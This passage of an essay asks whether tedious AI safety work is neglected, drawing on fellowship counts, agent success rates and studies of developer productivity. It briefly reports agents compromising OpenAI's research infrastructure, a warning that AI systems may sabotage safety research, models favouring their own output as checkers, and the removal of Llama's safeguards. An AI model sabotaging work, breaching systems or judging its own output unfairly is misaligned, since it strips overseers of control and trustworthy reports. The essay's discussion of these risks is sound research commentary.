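Someone can do useful work well and still help the wrong project. One AI researcher with about 15 years' experience of debates about extinction risk argues that no technical field, including alignment, is safe in itself. An obedient AI system will help its user write the code for a more dangerous one. Interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internals, also help developers build the next model faster. Almost any technique that makes AI systems do what people want goes straight into companies' products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company will try to use interpretability commercially, for customers who need to explain their decisions.

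Dai adds that safety work can bring a release forward without making a system more capable. If leaders hold a system back while they can see an unsolved problem, solving it removes the obstacle and leaves less time for the problems nobody has noticed. People have long argued about this in connection with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, defended work on it. As Dai summarises his view, researchers may need to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones.

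One reader doubted that leaders hold systems back at all. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems despite known faults, fixing a fault makes those systems safer without bringing their release forward much. Another reader thought that fear of helping AI developers had done more to stop people trying concrete alignment ideas than to slow AI down. Others had the opposite impression, and this seems hard to measure.

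The researcher who argued that no field is safe in itself did not conclude that people should stop doing safety research. Faster progress can sometimes reduce risk, for instance by preventing a stockpile of computing power from building up for a later system to exploit all at once. The researcher advised people to work out who will receive a result and what the recipients will do with it. One reader replied that demonstrations and tests of dangerous abilities are nearly always good, including BadLlama, which showed that people could remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama model. Another reader pointed out that this depended on publication, because if only an unscrupulous company had the findings, it would simply have instructions for removing safeguards.

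This objection applies especially to tedious work, because datasets, benchmarks and shared software are useful to almost anyone who builds AI. METR uses HCAST to track what AI systems can do, but a developer could use the same tasks to find out what to improve. Still, companies have good reason to pay for dull work that improves their products, which includes most of what Cotra calls schlep. Work that no company profits from, such as timing people on tasks so that outsiders can judge a model, is the most likely to stay undone, and it is probably also less likely to speed up AI development.

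### When tedium is a good sign

Tedium has no term of its own in the formula above. It can strengthen the case for joining by keeping n low, and it can weaken the case by lowering a person's output. It does not affect V. This is why Graham warned founders not to seek out unpleasant work for its own sake.

Tedium can, however, affect what you infer from neglect. If hardly anyone is working on a problem, a likely reason is that others looked at it and decided it wasn't worth their time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all problems, pleasant or tedious, are worth solving, and that people can partly tell which. They neglect 10% of the pleasant problems that are worth solving and 90% of those that aren't, so a neglected pleasant problem has only a 10% chance of being worth solving. They neglect 70% of the tedious problems that are worth solving and 90% of those that aren't,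 so a neglected tedious problem has a 44% chance. Neglect lowers the chance from 50% in both cases, but by much less for tedious problems, because tedium may have kept people away from good ones.

Tedium is a reason to choose a problem only if it is what kept other people away. If they avoided the problem because nobody could see how to solve it, or because several teams had quietly failed, its dullness is no reason to work on it. Even a 44% chance does not replace finding out whether anyone needs the result. METR's shortage of hard tasks is a reason to write some, even for someone who would enjoy it.

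## Is tedious safety work still neglected?

Tedium leaves useful work undone only if people have to do it and too few are willing. Both conditions have changed since 2021, when an Anthropic employee described a shortage of engineers. Thousands of people now train for AI safety each year, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, do some of the routine work.

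### Who is entering the field

In 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people working on AI safety, counted the field's fellowships, which are training programmes meant to lead to jobs. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and roughly seven other fellowships to train about 300 people for all other work, such as managing programmes, recruiting, communications and founding organisations.

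They also said that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts may get hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer come from people who meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look. The same organisations estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do the other work, so the split among fellows is roughly the same as the split among jobs. The difference in applicants is stronger evidence, but Kairos and Constellation base it on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know. They were also promoting a three-month residency for people who want these roles.

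Their explanation is the lack of a route into the work, not tedium. Aspiring researchers can work through a well-known series of programmes (BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS) and then apply for a junior post, but people who would make good programme managers have no such series. Organisations won't give important jobs to untested people, and hardly anyone gives those people a chance to prove themselves. Many therefore take a research fellowship and become researchers, even if research doesn't suit them.

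This fits the hiring pattern better than schlep blindness does. Hundreds of people apply, so many have noticed these jobs and want them. Employers are short of applicants who already know the field, and those people can see that research offers training and credentials. One reader of the announcement added that research has more status. Simply Statistics blamed similar incentives for the neglect of software.

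Unconscious avoidance could still have played a part earlier. Perhaps the people who set up fellowships never thought of one for programme managers because the subject bored them. Nobody has tested this, but the residency could provide some evidence. It planned to take 15 to 30 people from June to August 2026 and aims to place most of those who want jobs within a year. If people who know the field take these jobs once training and a credential are available, the missing career path was probably the main obstacle. If they still choose research, distaste becomes a more likely explanation, whether or not they are aware of it.

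"Tedious" may not be the right word for these jobs. The projects suggested for residents include running a conference, setting up travel grants and building recruitment systems for small organisations. They involve a lot of organising and dealing with people, which is closer to what Graham hoped to avoid in 1995 than to labelling data.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, makes a more optimistic case for practical work. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he lists 39 projects he would be excited to see happen. He calls this "well-scoped object-level work", meaning work with a clear goal and a definite result. One project is to train models to deceive, so that researchers can study deception and how to detect it. Another is to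 build classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He thinks the field also needs people in law, policy, security and operations.

Karnofsky believes that people haven't appreciated how much of this work now exists. That resembles Graham's claim that people fail to notice good projects, but Karnofsky doesn't blame tedium. Years ago, most people in AI safety theorised about alignment or tried to persuade others to care, which 80,000 Hours describes as frustrating work with little feedback. Karnofsky thinks this has completely reversed, because people can now tell whether they have solved the problem they set out to solve. Many researchers would presumably enjoy that more than the older conceptual work. Each project on his list will include some dull hours, but the list as a whole probably isn't tedious.

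The list also doesn't show that these projects are neglected. Anthropic, for example, had already developed classifiers against jailbreaks. Karnofsky isn't a neutral judge of such work, since he does it at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, which gives him a large financial stake. He argues that joining a company like Anthropic is the best option for many people, though he thinks outside groups can do just as much good.

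If well-scoped projects are as satisfying as Karnofsky suggests, the thousands of new research fellows should be glad to take them. Wentworth's account of streetlighting predicts the same. Kairos and Constellation agree with Karnofsky that there are plenty of projects, but say the field lacks people to plan and run them. This suggests that in 2026 the field lacks managers more than researchers. Neither source reports how many fellows write test questions or maintain software, so it's unclear from their figures whether those jobs still go undone.

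### What AI agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish the company's research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

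The success rate depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for signs that something had gone wrong. This is a chore, and agents now do much of it. But they succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Much of that work is unglamorous too, so how tedious a task is doesn't reliably predict whether agents can take it over.

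OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time a person would need. Its researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. Between March and October they may have become better at choosing, so improvement in the agents may explain only part of the increase. The figures cover OpenAI's research in general, so any conclusion about how well agents do safety work is an inference.

An agent that can't finish a task alone may still save a researcher time, but someone has to step in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, and that the computing bill for the heaviest users' agents reached $23,000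 a day. Ten days at that rate would cost $230,000, about as much as the high end of Rein's guess for all the HCAST baselines. A small nonprofit could therefore leave a dull task undone even though an agent is capable of it.

Epoch AI got less encouraging results when it graded AI systems on tasks from its own work by the standards it expects of employees. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that grading them takes more work than most benchmarks do. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

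With an average of 82% and no task up to standard, a person would still have to find and fix the remaining faults every time. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them less reliable as checkers. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because an agent can finish a task without help and still deliver something an employer would send back. Epoch AI's tasks are also a small sample from one organisation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about research without a fixed goal. The team calls its findings tentative, and it recruited some collaborators who didn't share its already well-known views on self-improving AI.

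### From more code to more software

Economists have measured what happens after programmers use AI to write more code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. It matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compares their output.

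Developers recorded 40% more changes to code with tools that complete lines as they type. The total increase reached 140% when they added agents they could direct step by step, and 180% when they added autonomous agents. But they started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), releases on popular app stores also rose, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

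Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain can shrink like this. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the time needed for a release, AI makes that part k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then increase by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

A 180% increase means k is 2.8. If s is 36%, the formula gives 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. Demirer and colleagues did not measure these shares, and developers may also have made more but smaller changes. But they also attribute the lost gains to human work later in the process.

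Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for the bottleneck directly by studying 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They used differences in when firms adopted AI to separate its effect from other trends. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer to check code, asked for revisions more often and left more comments. Agents had made writing code faster but added to the work of reading it, which few programmers enjoy more than writing it.

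Neither study covers AI safety, but building an evaluation takes much the same steps as building other software, plus extra ones such as timing how long people take on each task. If AI has sped up safety work in a similar way, the unfinished work has probably shifted from writing code to checking it, and a shortage of people to check it would delay projects more than before.

### Dull work that still needs people

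Carlsmith worries that nobody will put in the schlep needed to automate alignment research, and he sees a lack of data as a related obstacle. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for AI systems to learn from and few experts who can give them feedback. People would have to supply more examples and more expert feedback before agents could take over much of the research.

They also have to specify the tasks. An agent can monitor a training run because someone has decided what counts as trouble. Deciding what a safety evaluation should measure is harder, and AI systems could not yet design useful evaluations for METR. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, but designing a new evaluation often depends on both.

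How much checking is left depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can judge by a number, such as how often a model cheats, or by experiment, as in biology. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking the arguments through, and on which they have a poor record of reaching agreement. If he is right, agents will take over the more routine experiments first, and researchers will have to spend more time on the confusing questions that Wentworth accuses them of avoiding. Carlsmith hopes the automated experiments would then help people judge the conceptual work too.

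Companies will pay to solve some of these problems, since they need reliable ways to check AI work in every field. But Carlsmith points out that mistakes in safety research can do more harm. A company can try again if a flawed idea ruins a training run, but it may not be able to if it accepts a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe. He adds that a reviewer can usually trust that a human colleague is trying to do good work. With an AI system, the reviewer may also have to check for deliberate sabotage, which takes much more care than checking for honest mistakes.

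Agents also create extra security work when they misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service used for training. According to Help Net Security, some training later resumed under tighter security, while one kind of training on the newest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks.

AI has made it harder to recruit people for experiments. METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025, and in August 2025 it began a new experiment to see whether this had changed. By November, about 40 developers were taking part, compared with 16 in the original (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). But the experiment required developers to do some tasks without AI, and more and more developers refused to join on those terms. *We are Changing our Developer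 Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) concluded that the results were unreliable.

METR's researchers think developers' refusals to work without AI probably made it look less helpful than it was, presumably because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to give it up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. The developers who refused knew what they were turning down, so more money might have persuaded some of them. METR also could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Its human baselines have a similar recruitment problem because they also require people to work without AI, and an agent can't replace a person in either the study or the baselines.

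None of these studies measured whether agents can coordinate organisations. Outside evaluators still need a company to give them access and information, and shared data still needs an owner. Kairos and Constellation think the field already has more good ideas ready to carry out than it can coordinate, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. That forecast favours the roles they train people for. If it is right, the schleps left for people will be more like the bank deals that put programmers off fixing payments than like labelling data.
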